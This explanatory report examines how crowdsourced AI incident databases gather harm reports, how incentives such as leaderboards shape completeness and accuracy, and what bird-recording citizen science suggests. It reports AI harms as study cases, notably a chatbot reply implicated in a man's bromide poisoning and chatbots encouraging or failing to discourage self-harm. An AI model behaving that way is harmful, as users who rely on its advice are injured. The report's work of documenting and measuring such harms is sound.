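# Incentives and data quality in crowdsourced reporting of AI harms

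## How a harm becomes a report

Crowdsourced reporting of AI harms builds a public record of the injuries, losses and other damage that AI systems cause, using voluntary accounts from people outside the responsible companies. Much of the material is news coverage, which volunteers forward or software collects. Legal duties to report are rare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, May 2026) found that only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York required reports about AI in particular, and that none of the three had to publish the reports it received. The public record therefore depends on who chooses to report, and on whatever reward, recognition, duty or protection moves them to do so.

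### One case and six filters

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department in 2024 and said his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing it with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He hallucinated and tried to escape, and staff placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

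Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. This poisoning passed all six, but it barely passed some of them.

Detection means that someone can notice the harm. The man's paranoia looked like a psychiatric illness, and the laboratory's chloride test also picks up bromide, so the first abnormal result was a falsely high chloride level. The doctors identified bromide as the cause, with help from a poison control service, because his other blood values did not fit a real excess of chloride.

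Attribution means that someone recognises the part AI played. On arrival, the man mentioned no medicines or supplements. He told the doctors about the bromide and the chatbot only as he got better. If he hadn't, the hospital would have treated a bromide poisoning without knowing that AI was involved.

A harm is recorded only if somebody creates a record of it and that record survives. The man's medical notes survived, but the doctors never had access to his ChatGPT conversation, so they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5. The reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account believable but doesn't establish what he read, because the chatbot's answers vary and build on earlier messages.

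A harm is disclosed when the record of it reaches someone who reports it. In this case the doctors did, publishing it in a medical journal on 5 August 2025. No rule requires a hospital to publish such a case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added little information. Live Science reports in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* that a spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, which say the product is not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

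Capture happens when a database picks up the report. The AI Incident Database recorded the case as *Incident 1166*, with five documents attached: the journal article and stories from Gizmodo, Live Science, the Guardian and the Times of India.

Scope is the database's definition of what belongs in it. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They record documented allegations and do not rule on every factual claim, so the missing conversation did not rule the case out. If the man had read the same answer and ignored it, the case would normally have been excluded at this point, because the guide does not usually count a wrong answer as an incident if nobody relies on it.

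The share of harms that ends up in the record is the product of the shares that get through each filter. If, for illustration, half of the harms reaching each of the six filters get through, 1 in 64 (about 1.6 per cent) is recorded. If one filter then lets every harm through, for example because every doctor starts asking patients about chatbots, the share doubles to about 3.1 per cent, although the harms are the same.

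### Terms and collections

Here, an AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. An AI hazard is a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. A report is one document or account describing an incident, and one incident may have many reports. A submitter is a person who sends a report to a database, often someone who read about the harm rather than suffered it. An editor decides whether to accept a submission and which incident it belongs to.

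Three public collections cover AI harms in general, and each draws these lines a little differently.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was set up for that purpose. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gave the number of reports that May as 6,173. By mid-November the newest entries on AIID's home page had numbers as high as 1828, but editors retire duplicates, so the count of incidents is probably a little lower. AIID treats near harms as incidents and files hazards separately as "issues". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected to align that term with "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues".

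The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which held about 19,565 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. AIM uses software where AIID relies on submitters and editors. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The resulting collection is broad and rather loose. For example, one hazard dated 2 December 2026 consists of Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could end humanity. The software also groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general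 trend stories, three individual cases remained.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest project that publishes its entries as an open spreadsheet. It also accepts submissions from the public (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Its definition of an incident covers events that cause or could cause harm, including some that AIM would call hazards, but only if they have become public.

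These differences affect any count. In December 2026 AIM listed as a hazard an AI-driven attack on two Greek ministries that security staff had stopped. Under AIID's rule the same event could be an incident, because people independent of the attacking system prevented the harm. A single incident can also cover very different numbers of people. AIID counts the man who ate bromide as one incident, and it also counts as one incident a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Paeth and colleagues treat this as a continuing problem for editors, because a popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way and a database needs a rule for whether to count that as one incident or thousands.

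### What a count of reports measures

Three quantities multiply to give the number of reports:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in users, conversations, miles driven or whatever unit suits the system. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred passes all six filters and ends up in the record. Each recorded harm counts once here, however many articles cover it. The formula gives an expected number because actual counts vary by chance. If it gives 10, a real year could easily bring 7 or 13. Raw counts mix these three factors together, according to Mengesha and colleagues and to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

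An invented example shows how far the mixture can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harms that occurred | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 2% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 30 |

If use of a system triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and the share of harms reported rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the number of reports triples. Someone who saw only the reports and assumed that use and the reporting rate had stayed the same would conclude that the system had become three times as dangerous. Someone who knew that use had tripled but assumed that the reporting rate was still 1 per cent would conclude that the danger per use had not changed.

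Real counts are easy to misread in this way. In a *TIME* article about AI's growing potential for harm, Booth (2026) cited AIID figures that rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. AI use and press interest in AI also grew enormously over those years. Editors' working habits affect the counts too. AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) explains that some came from working through older reporting, including a concentrated batch from Kosovo. The jump in Kosovan incidents in mid-2026 therefore reflects the editors' work through older reports. AIM partly corrects for press attention by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. This measure doesn't account for how often the systems are used.

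Self-driving cars offer a cleaner test because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, so the probability that such a crash is reported should be high and fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from industry figures, and the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

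Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm shows the same pattern, but the evidence is much weaker. They estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60 per cent to about a third. Over the same period, matching incidents in AIID rose from 2 to 12. The calculation relies on OpenAI's measurements of its own models, which the researchers extrapolated to competing products. Once they allowed for error, their simulation gave only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

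Reports can show trends in harm even when the reporting probability is low, as long as that probability stays constant. If reporting had stayed at 1 per cent in the invented example, the two years would have produced 10 and 15 reports, the same ratio as the harms. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one year with the next, because a stable bias cancels out. Incentives such as contributor rankings, payments and legal duties are meant to raise the reporting probability, so after they are introduced, reports should rise even if harm is falling. Without some outside measure, the effect of a successful incentive can't be distinguished from AI getting worse.

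### Four meanings of data quality

People who ask whether crowdsourced reports are any good may have four different things in mind.

Completeness is the share of harms that appear in the record. Incident 1166 shows that at least one person replaced salt with bromide after asking a chatbot, but not how many others did so, fell mildly ill and stopped.

A record of harms is representative if the harms in it resemble those left out in kind, place and victim. It can be representative without being complete. A database that held 1 per cent of all harms, drawn evenly, would show the right proportions of fraud, injury and discrimination. One that held half of all harms but none from outside the English-speaking world would be more complete but less representative. Collections built on news lean towards sudden, dramatic events.

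An individual record is accurate if it correctly states what happened, when, and through which system. AIID dates Incident 1166 to 5 August 2025, when the article came out, because the doctors did not give the date of admission. An editor's note explains that the man was in hospital in 2024, but anyone who downloads the data and counts incidents by year will put this one in the wrong year. Such gaps are common. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 AIID incidents involving self-driving vehicles and found an average delay of 170 days. The causal claim in Incident 1166 is harder to check than the date, and the database words it as an allegation.

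Labels are consistent if independent reviewers choose the same one for the same record. Researchers measure this by inter-rater agreement, the rate at which reviewers' labels match, often corrected for matches that would happen by chance. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, since reviewers can share a mistake. A machine labeled Incident 1166 "false or misleading information", but a careful reader could also defend the same scheme's category for the failures and limitations of AI systems. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. MIT's team ran the test because its tracker depends on automatic labels for AIID's incidents.

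An incentive can improve one of these four aspects of data quality and damage another. Paying for each report, for example, might well raise completeness but lower accuracy. A claim that a scheme "improves data quality" therefore means little unless it specifies which aspect the scheme improves.

### The comparison with citizen science

Much of the evidence on volunteer reporting comes from citizen science, research in which volunteers collect or classify the data. Bird recording is the richest source, but applying any of its findings to AI harms requires a separate argument.

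eBird is a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that began in 2002 and lets anyone submit the birds they have seen. It now has records from every country. Christensen and Hoff (2024), in *Incorporating circuit theory into a dynamic model for crowd-sourced observations*, describe two ways of contributing. A user can simply note that a species was present at some place. Or the user can file a complete checklist, which lists every bird the person observed, with the counts and the length of time spent watching. By filing one, the observer states that nothing noticed and identified was left out, so a species missing from the list carries information: somebody looked for an hour and did not find it.

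The time spent is part of what ecologists call observer effort, meaning the time, distance and attention a volunteer put into looking, whether or not anything turned up. Effort varies widely between places. Christensen and Hoff sorted more than five million checklists from the eastern United States for 2013 to 2017 by county and week. Some counties, often those with large cities or well-known parks, had hundreds of hours of watching in a single week, while about 29 per cent of the county-weeks had no checklist. The distortion this unevenness causes is called spatial bias. Where volunteers record their hours, a researcher can correct for part of it. Ten orioles in a hundred hours of watching suggest fewer birds than five orioles in ten hours, though the raw count is higher.

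iNaturalist is an online platform where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi, and other users help to name the species. The photograph lets strangers check the identification, which a written bird list does not. But a photograph does not show how long its owner looked, or which common species he walked past without taking out his phone. Records of this kind, made whenever and wherever volunteers chose and with no account of effort, are opportunistic data. Single sightings in eBird are opportunistic too.

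AI incident reports share several limitations with bird records. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) find their material passively, by reading an article about an incident and then submitting it. They don't record the times they read the news and found no AI harm. Of the 5,866 submissions the researchers counted, 4,932 came from 123 named people, so the interests and languages of a small group can skew the whole collection, just as a keen birdwatcher's home county can be overrepresented in bird records. In both fields, a lack of reports doesn't establish that nothing happened. Abraham and colleagues call the earliest stage of any AI harm "no evidenced occurrence" and warn that it may reflect only the limits of detection and reporting.

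The comparison is weak in ways that matter for incentives. A birdwatcher who doubts a sighting can go to the same marsh and look, but a harmful conversation with a chatbot is private, and usually only the user and the company can read it. In the bromide case, even the patient's doctors could not read the conversation, so recruiting more volunteers or paying them more would not have uncovered it.

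Unlike the birds on a birdwatcher's list, the people and companies involved in an AI harm may have reasons to keep it private. Someone whom a chatbot encouraged towards self-harm, or who lost savings to a cloned voice, may feel ashamed, fear for a job or not want strangers to know. Mengesha and colleagues regard some harms of this kind as "too diffuse, private or personal to be reported", and suggest using surveys and company data instead. Companies have a motive to stay silent because a record of failures that would help engineers may also help a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor lists this double use among the reasons why collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions is politically difficult.

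Observer effort is also harder to define. A harm reaches an AIID submitter through a victim, perhaps a doctor or lawyer, and a journalist, and searching the news for longer won't turn up a story that no journalist wrote. Lastly, bird researchers have been able to check volunteers' data against government surveys. Christensen and Hoff cite studies in which population trends from complete checklists closely matched those from the surveys, provided that volunteers had filed enough checklists in the region. Crash reports allow a similar check for self-driving cars, but Mengesha and colleagues found no public count of harmful chatbot conversations.

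There are four competing approaches to organising reporting under these conditions: an open record built by volunteers, a programme that measures and directs volunteers' effort, payment for reports, and legal duties to report backed by surveys. Their supporters disagree about what rewards do to reporting, whether anyone can estimate the harms that go unreported, and whether expert checking makes reports accurate.

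## The case for an open record built by volunteers

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started AIID in 2018 as a spreadsheet. A few other people were already keeping lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes those lists as hard to use, incomplete and each shaped by one person's view of the subject. The paper takes aviation as its model, because airlines and regulators share a database of accidents and near misses, with flight logs and expert investigations. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to the shared database. AI developers had nothing similar and kept repeating one another's mistakes. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) gives the example of Google software tagging Black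 people as gorillas in 2015 and Meta software labelling videos of Black men as primates in 2021.

Nobody investigates most AI failures the way aviation authorities investigate a crash. So the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects documents that are already public, and anyone can submit them.

### Why the door is open

The main argument for an open record built by volunteers is that it needs no company's permission. Companies know the most about how their systems fail, and McGregor hoped that they and governments would eventually share what they had. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as the founders hoped, largely because companies fear lawsuits.

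If AIID had waited for companies to report incidents, it would have been almost empty. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from the companies that built or used a system involved in an incident, hoping to collect the technical detail that news stories lack. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025. Of the 163 reports with the tag, it found that only five were official responses from a responsible company, and no company appeared to have sent one in directly.

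On the AI Incident Database's *About* page, the project's staff also tell people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway. This makes sense because editors can discard a poor submission but cannot recover a case that a hesitant reader never sent. Experts have never agreed on what counts as artificial intelligence, so the editors judge reports by rules that they expand as new cases arrive, an approach described in the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Strict entry rules written in 2018 might have fit chatbot companions and cloned voices poorly, since few people had encountered either by then.

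The last argument is that an open record can accommodate disagreement. AIID began at the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose board they share with civil society groups. Its members once failed to agree on whether to endorse a Google dataset and competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, because some doubted that anyone should improve the recognition of people at all. McGregor concluded that such a body could not issue a single official account of each AI failure. Instead, the database would hold the documents and give each incident a number, and different groups could attach their own classifications. He borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly known software security flaw a number that everyone in the field can cite.

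### From a link to an incident

Suppose a reader came across the Guardian's story about the bromide poisoning after an editor had already created Incident 1166 from the journal article. The reader enters the story's web address, title, author, date and text in the public submission form. The form can fetch much of this, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat fetched text as a draft and compare it with the original.

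An editor then checks that the document describes a specific event, that AI mattered to the outcome, and that harm or near harm followed. The editor also searches the database for the people, places, systems and distinctive phrases in the story, to see whether the event already has an entry. The Guardian story matches Incident 1166, so it becomes another report under that entry. If the man later sued, news of the lawsuit would go there too, because it would concern the same event.

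When the search finds nothing, the editor leaves the incident number blank and the submission becomes a new incident. If the result is unclear, editors should keep the report and ask for a review instead of guessing. For a new incident, the editor writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and names the system, its developer, the organisation or person who used it, and whoever was harmed. The person who sent the first document gets credit for the incident.

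Other groups can then classify an incident under a taxonomy, a fixed set of labels. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote one that separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the incident. It also marks each label as known or only possible, which suits a collection made from incomplete news stories. One incident can have labels from both taxonomies.

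This freedom has left much of the database unclassified. When Paeth and colleagues counted in 2024, the Georgetown scheme covered 214 of more than 750 incidents and the other covered 188, or roughly a quarter each. Applying a taxonomy by hand takes time, and a volunteer project cannot require anyone to do it.

### Credit, rankings and who contributes

The AI Incident Database (AIID) offers submitters recognition instead of payment, beginning with credit for new incidents. A leaderboard ranks submitters, journalists and news sites by their number of reports in the database. A contributor calendar, described in the database's *Apps and Summaries*, shows who submitted reports on each day of the year.

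Regular submitters could also become editors. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reported that half of the active editors held their positions because they had submitted many high-quality incidents. Unlike the leaderboard, this reward requires somebody to judge the quality of the work first.

McGregor's 2020 paper justified the leaderboard in one sentence, which said that experience with gamification, the use of points and rankings outside games, had shown that people volunteer more eagerly for a shared resource when it constantly recognises their total contributions. The paper cited no study for this. There seems to be no published test of the leaderboard's effect on AIID, and a simple before-and-after comparison would not work because the leaderboard existed before the database opened to public submissions. Experiments with awards and rankings in other volunteer projects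 can offer only indirect evidence.

The rankings do show how few people do most of the work. These were the top three places in mid-2026:

| Contributor | New incidents | Reports added to existing incidents | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 1,011 | 3,336 |
| Anonymous | 156 | 244 | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 230 | 417 |

The first two columns do not add up to the third, so the rankings evidently count somewhat different things. "Anonymous" combines everyone who gave no name.

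Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in spring 2026, of which 934 were anonymous. The leaderboard gives the same total, so the two sets of figures probably date from about the same time. If so, Atherton, the lead editor, had sent 57 per cent of all submissions, and Lam, a former editor, another 7 per cent. The other 121 named contributors had sent about 1,180 between them, an average of fewer than ten each. The typical contributor had sent fewer still, since Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report.

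In 2024, Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports. By spring 2026, the number of reports had risen by more than three-quarters, but the number of named submitters had risen by just over a quarter. Some submitters look for stories with keyword alerts and searches, or use language models and Google Translate to cover stories that are not in English.

AIID's submitters and editors, then, overlap. The About page named only two incident editors in mid-2026, Atherton and McGregor, and the person who finds most of the reports is also the person most likely to decide whether they qualify. This arrangement may well have advantages, because one experienced editor who applies a written guide can be more consistent than a hundred occasional volunteers. But for more than half of the submissions, the crowd did not supply the report and probably did not check it independently.

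Atherton's interests may have shaped the collection too. In 2023 he said he was particularly interested in ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues later found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter. They cautioned that the prominence of such cases could reflect who was submitting, because a small team of editors had sent in many of the reports on government uses of AI. Counts of incidents by type of police technology could therefore partly reflect the editors' interests.

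### What the leaderboard rewards

A ranking by number of reports gives one point for each accepted document, however hard it was to find. Suppose one volunteer spends an afternoon reading court filings and finds a wrongful benefit decision that no newspaper has covered. Another spends the afternoon finding and submitting ten articles about a famous deepfake. The second volunteer finishes nine points ahead, although only the first added a harm that was missing from the record.

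Extra articles about a known case have some use. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident because people often disagree about what happened, and because more varied wording makes an incident easier to find by searching. The eighteen reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, include differing views on how far the technology was to blame. The separate ranking for new incidents corrects part of the problem, since only the volunteer with the court filing would score there. But neither ranking rewards a corrected date, a translated source or a case from a country that the database barely covers.

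The ranking also counts a bare link the same as a complete submission. Kate Perkins, then an editor, said in the 2023 account that finding the first date of harm and the developer of a system could take a lot of time, and that full submissions reduced the work. The ranking gives volunteers no reason to do that research. But it counts only reports in the database, so worthless submissions don't improve a volunteer's position as long as editors catch them.

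The number of reports per incident is also a poor measure of public attention, which McGregor's 2020 paper had suggested it could be. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident and learned that a single prolific submitter often supplied many of them. One such submitter described searching until new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. Because report counts depend partly on how long one person searched, Richards and colleagues left them out of their main analysis.

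Atherton's lead could affect other volunteers as well. A newcomer with ten reports has no realistic hope of reaching 3,336, so the top of the table may motivate only people already near it. This is a guess, but a researcher could use the dates and names on AIID's submissions to at least check whether people submit more as they approach a place on the table.

### Harms that do not fit one entry

Editors need an event with a date, a victim and limits, but some AI harms have no clear date, victim or limits. Lam said the hardest part of the work was deciding whether something was an incident at all.

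Incident dates are often uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when officials had introduced the faulty component. They could not easily say when the harm ended either, since the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose between recording one incident and recording one for each family, and AIID has a single entry for the scandal. Under the current guide, editors dealing with difficult dates use the date of the event if they can, then the date of the first harm, then that of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. This keeps editors consistent, but a chart of incidents by year mixes several kinds of date.

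Repeated failures again raise the question of whether to count one incident or many. AIID classes a repeat as a variant, meaning a separate incident that involves the same system as one already recorded and has similar causes and harms. This works when a source describes each event, but often it doesn't. A news story about an investigation into a car maker, for example, may cover many crashes without enough detail to tell them apart. An entry may therefore cover one crash or a dozen. One AIID entry concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents in the database related to Tesla crashes.

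The October 2026 guide allows an entry for a long campaign as a whole, such as Russian disinformation that uses generated text and video, alongside entries for events within it, if each is useful and supported by evidence. Readers can then look up either the campaign or a single event, but a researcher who adds up the entries may count the same harm twice.

AIID also includes harm to society where it is hard to identify an injured individual. One entry concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider such incidents perhaps the most difficult to analyse or compare with others.

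Some facts will never be known under any reporting system. A company may have deleted its logs or changed its model, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently. Paeth and colleagues argue that similar uncertainty has not stopped people in aviation or cybersecurity from reporting incidents, and that compulsory reporting would not remove it. This is a fair defence of keeping imperfect records, although it doesn't make them easier to count.

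### What news reports can teach

McGregor wanted engineers to learn from one another's failures. Richards and colleagues argue that AIID falls short of this aim because it depends on the press. Journalists seldom know how a system was built, what data its developers used or which safeguard failed. AIID has no investigators to find this out, as aviation does.

The few good official responses did little to help. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, and Google issued a statement after its Gemini model generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve but did not explain what they were learning or would do differently. They contrast these responses with Carl Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of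 risk because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

News coverage already leans towards dramatic events, and AIID's contributors submit only a small part of it, nearly all in English. Richards and colleagues therefore refuse to treat the database as a representative record of AI harm.

AIID's defenders can accept most of this and make a more modest claim. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a lower bound on the true number. Even an incomplete record can provide one without companies' cooperation. But the bound is only reliable if the recorded allegations are true and the entries do not overlap, and AIID guarantees neither. Mengesha and colleagues answer that so many harms go unreported that some overcounting hardly matters. That is convincing for common harms such as voice-cloning fraud, but weaker for rare and dramatic events, because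 the press may report nearly all of them and a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

Even a correct lower bound can be of little use. In the chatbot study described earlier, the lower bound for 2024 was two, while the estimated number of harmful conversations was 2.4 million. For 2025, the twelve matching incidents gave a bound of between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve described individual people, three reported safety tests that had elicited harmful replies, and three were general stories that covered many cases. Two of the general stories accounted for almost all of the increase, which was at least 5,000-fold, so the change in the bound cannot show a trend. One of those two stories used a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, not how many received a harmful reply.

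The record is more useful as a source of cases. McGregor (2020) describes a hypothetical manager at a social network that is about to add automatic translation. A search for "translate" would find the case of a user whom police arrested after software turned "good morning" into "attack them", and the manager could then decide to label translated posts clearly. One case is enough, because the manager needs to know that the failure can happen, not how often it does. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025, although that figure does not show how many changed a product after reading an entry.

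Feffer and colleagues used the database in a university course on AI and society. Students explored past incidents, then worked in teams to find and submit one that was missing. Afterward, the students had a stronger sense of how serious AI harms were and how urgently developers should address them. The researchers described the exercise as small and confined to one institution, and they measured the students' attitudes, not whether any of them went on to build safer systems.

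Richards and colleagues also propose using the database to study how people react after a harm. Incidents with no known developer or user of the system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with a tagged response. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, the attached reports described how parents, the school, police and lawmakers reacted. News stories are good evidence for this because journalists set out to cover the public reaction. Comparing responses across incidents still depends on how long contributors kept adding articles, and an incident may have no recorded response only because its submitter stopped following it.

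## The case for measuring and directing volunteers' effort

Some AIID submitters search for a whole afternoon and others react to one headline, but the database doesn't record how much effort each made. Ecologists have the same problem with wildlife records, and some argue that volunteer data become usable if volunteers record their effort and organisers reward visits to places few people go. The trials behind this view mostly followed birdwatchers and frog recorders, so applying it to AI harms is only a proposal.

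### Why sightings alone give no rate

A sighting rate is the number of birds seen divided by effort, measured in hours, miles or visits. Five wood thrushes seen in 10 hours of watching is a rate of 0.5 an hour, while five seen in 100 hours is 0.05, even though the two lists of sightings look the same.

Failing to record how many hours volunteers spent looking can also distort estimates of when something first appeared. Koh and Opitz (2023) studied when migratory birds first arrived in the north-eastern United States each spring from 2001 to 2021, and found that observers' effort significantly affected the recorded date. When more people are watching, someone is likely to notice the first bird sooner. The date of the first recorded case of a new kind of AI fraud may likewise depend on how many people were looking for it.

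eBird collects the hours through its submission form. In eBird's *What is a protocol, and which do I choose?*, staff ask volunteers to say what kind of outing it was. A "stationary" list comes from someone who went out to watch birds and stayed within about 30 metres of one spot, and a "traveling" list from someone who went further. Both need an exact start time and duration. A traveling list also needs the distance, and a path walked out and back counts once. A hawk noticed while gardening goes on an "incidental" list. The phone app can fill in the time and distance by itself, so most of this costs the birder nothing.

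The form also asks whether the list is complete. If it is, eBird treats each species left off as a count of zero. Incidental lists can never be complete, because someone who notices a bird while gardening is not paying attention to every bird. A zero means only that the observer did not detect the species, so a thrush that kept quiet in the undergrowth also counts as zero.

Volunteers have little reason to report that they found nothing, according to *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management*. Complete lists solve this problem because a birder reports dozens of non-detections simply by listing the birds that were there. Jason Hill, a former eBird reviewer, considers even a ten-minute list with no birds on it valuable.

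In *Best practices for making reliable inferences from citizen science data*, Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues used eBird records to estimate where species live. Their models improved most when they used complete checklists instead of bare sightings and accounted for the effort behind each list.

### Rewarding the search

Effort records let a researcher correct for uneven coverage, but they cannot supply observations from a place nobody visited. The central argument of *Improving big citizen science data* (Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues, 2019) is that statistical methods can reduce some biases, but only data collection can add information.

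On a trip to Malaita in the Solomon Islands, Corey Callaghan submitted 66 checklists to eBird, including its first record of the Malaita dwarf-kingfisher. At home in Sydney, he submits a checklist on most days while walking the dog. A leaderboard that counts checklists gives the same credit for one from Malaita as for one from a dog walk in Sydney.

Callaghan and colleagues propose scoring each visit by how much it would improve a particular statistical model. Past data can show which features of a visit made it influential, such as its distance from the nearest recorded site or the number of days since the last visit there. A site's score would fall after a visit, then gradually rise again. Volunteers who opted in would mark the area they were willing to cover and see a map of the most useful places within it.

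Under a scheme that rewards effort, volunteers would earn points for looking, whatever they saw. Callaghan and colleagues argue that rewards for finding particular species encourage people to chase rarities and make a scheme easier to game. The AI Incident Database's leaderboard rewards volunteers for what they find, since it gives credit for each accepted document.

### How Avicaching chose its rewards

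The Cornell Lab had already tried something similar on a small scale. On 27 March 2015 it started Avicaching in Tompkins and Cortland counties, New York. The game was named after geocaching, in which people use map coordinates to hunt for hidden objects. Ian Davies, an eBird project assistant, invited local birders to visit 50 locations over nine weeks and enter a draw for a pair of Zeiss binoculars. The organisers picked publicly accessible places with no earlier eBird records, emphasising farmland and forest.

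Each checklist from one of these places earned points, and more points meant a better chance in the draw. About a month later, Davies reported that 26 people had taken part and sent more than 275 checklists. The points for each checklist then began to vary by location, from 2 to 10.

The organisers had to decide how many points to award for each place. Birders ignore a reward that is too small, while one that is too large overrides all their other reasons for choosing a site. In *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, Xue, Davies and colleagues built a model to predict how birders would respond, so that software could choose the points.

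The model starts from habit. For each birder it takes the share of past trips that went to each site at the same time of year, and it gives newcomers the average pattern. It then predicts what fraction of the trips that used to go to site v will go to site u instead:

P(u, v) = exp(S(u, v)) ÷ Σₖ exp(S(k, v))

S(u, v) = w · φ(f(u, v), r(u)) + η · 1(u, v)

S is a score for how attractive site u is to someone who would normally go to v. The features f include the travel distance, the landscape, the site's popularity and the number of species a birder can expect there. The reward at u is r(u). φ combines the features and reward in various ways, and the weights w, which the model learns from birders' responses, set how much each combination matters. 1(u, v) equals 1 if u and v are the same site and 0 otherwise, so η is a bonus for going to the usual site. The division, in which k runs over all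 the sites, turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1.

The predicted share of trips to each site is then

y(u) = Σᵥ P(u, v) × x(v)

where x(v) is the site's old share. In words, a site's new share is whatever it keeps of its old trips plus whatever it draws from everywhere else.

A hypothetical example with two sites shows how a reward works. Birders have been making 90 per cent of their trips to site A and 10 per cent to site B. Staying at the same site adds 3 to its score, the reward adds 2 to B's score, and nothing else affects the choice. Without the reward, a trip that used to go to A scores 3 for staying and 0 for moving. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the fraction of these trips that stay at A is 20.1 ÷ 21.1, or 95 per cent. With the reward, moving scores 2. Exp(2) is about 7.4, so the fraction that stay falls to 20.1 ÷ 27.5, or 73 per cent.

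| | No reward at B | Reward effect of 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips from A that stay at A | 95% | 73% |
| Trips from A that move to B | 5% | 27% |
| Trips from B that stay at B | 95% | 99% |
| Predicted split between A and B | 86/14 | 66/34 |
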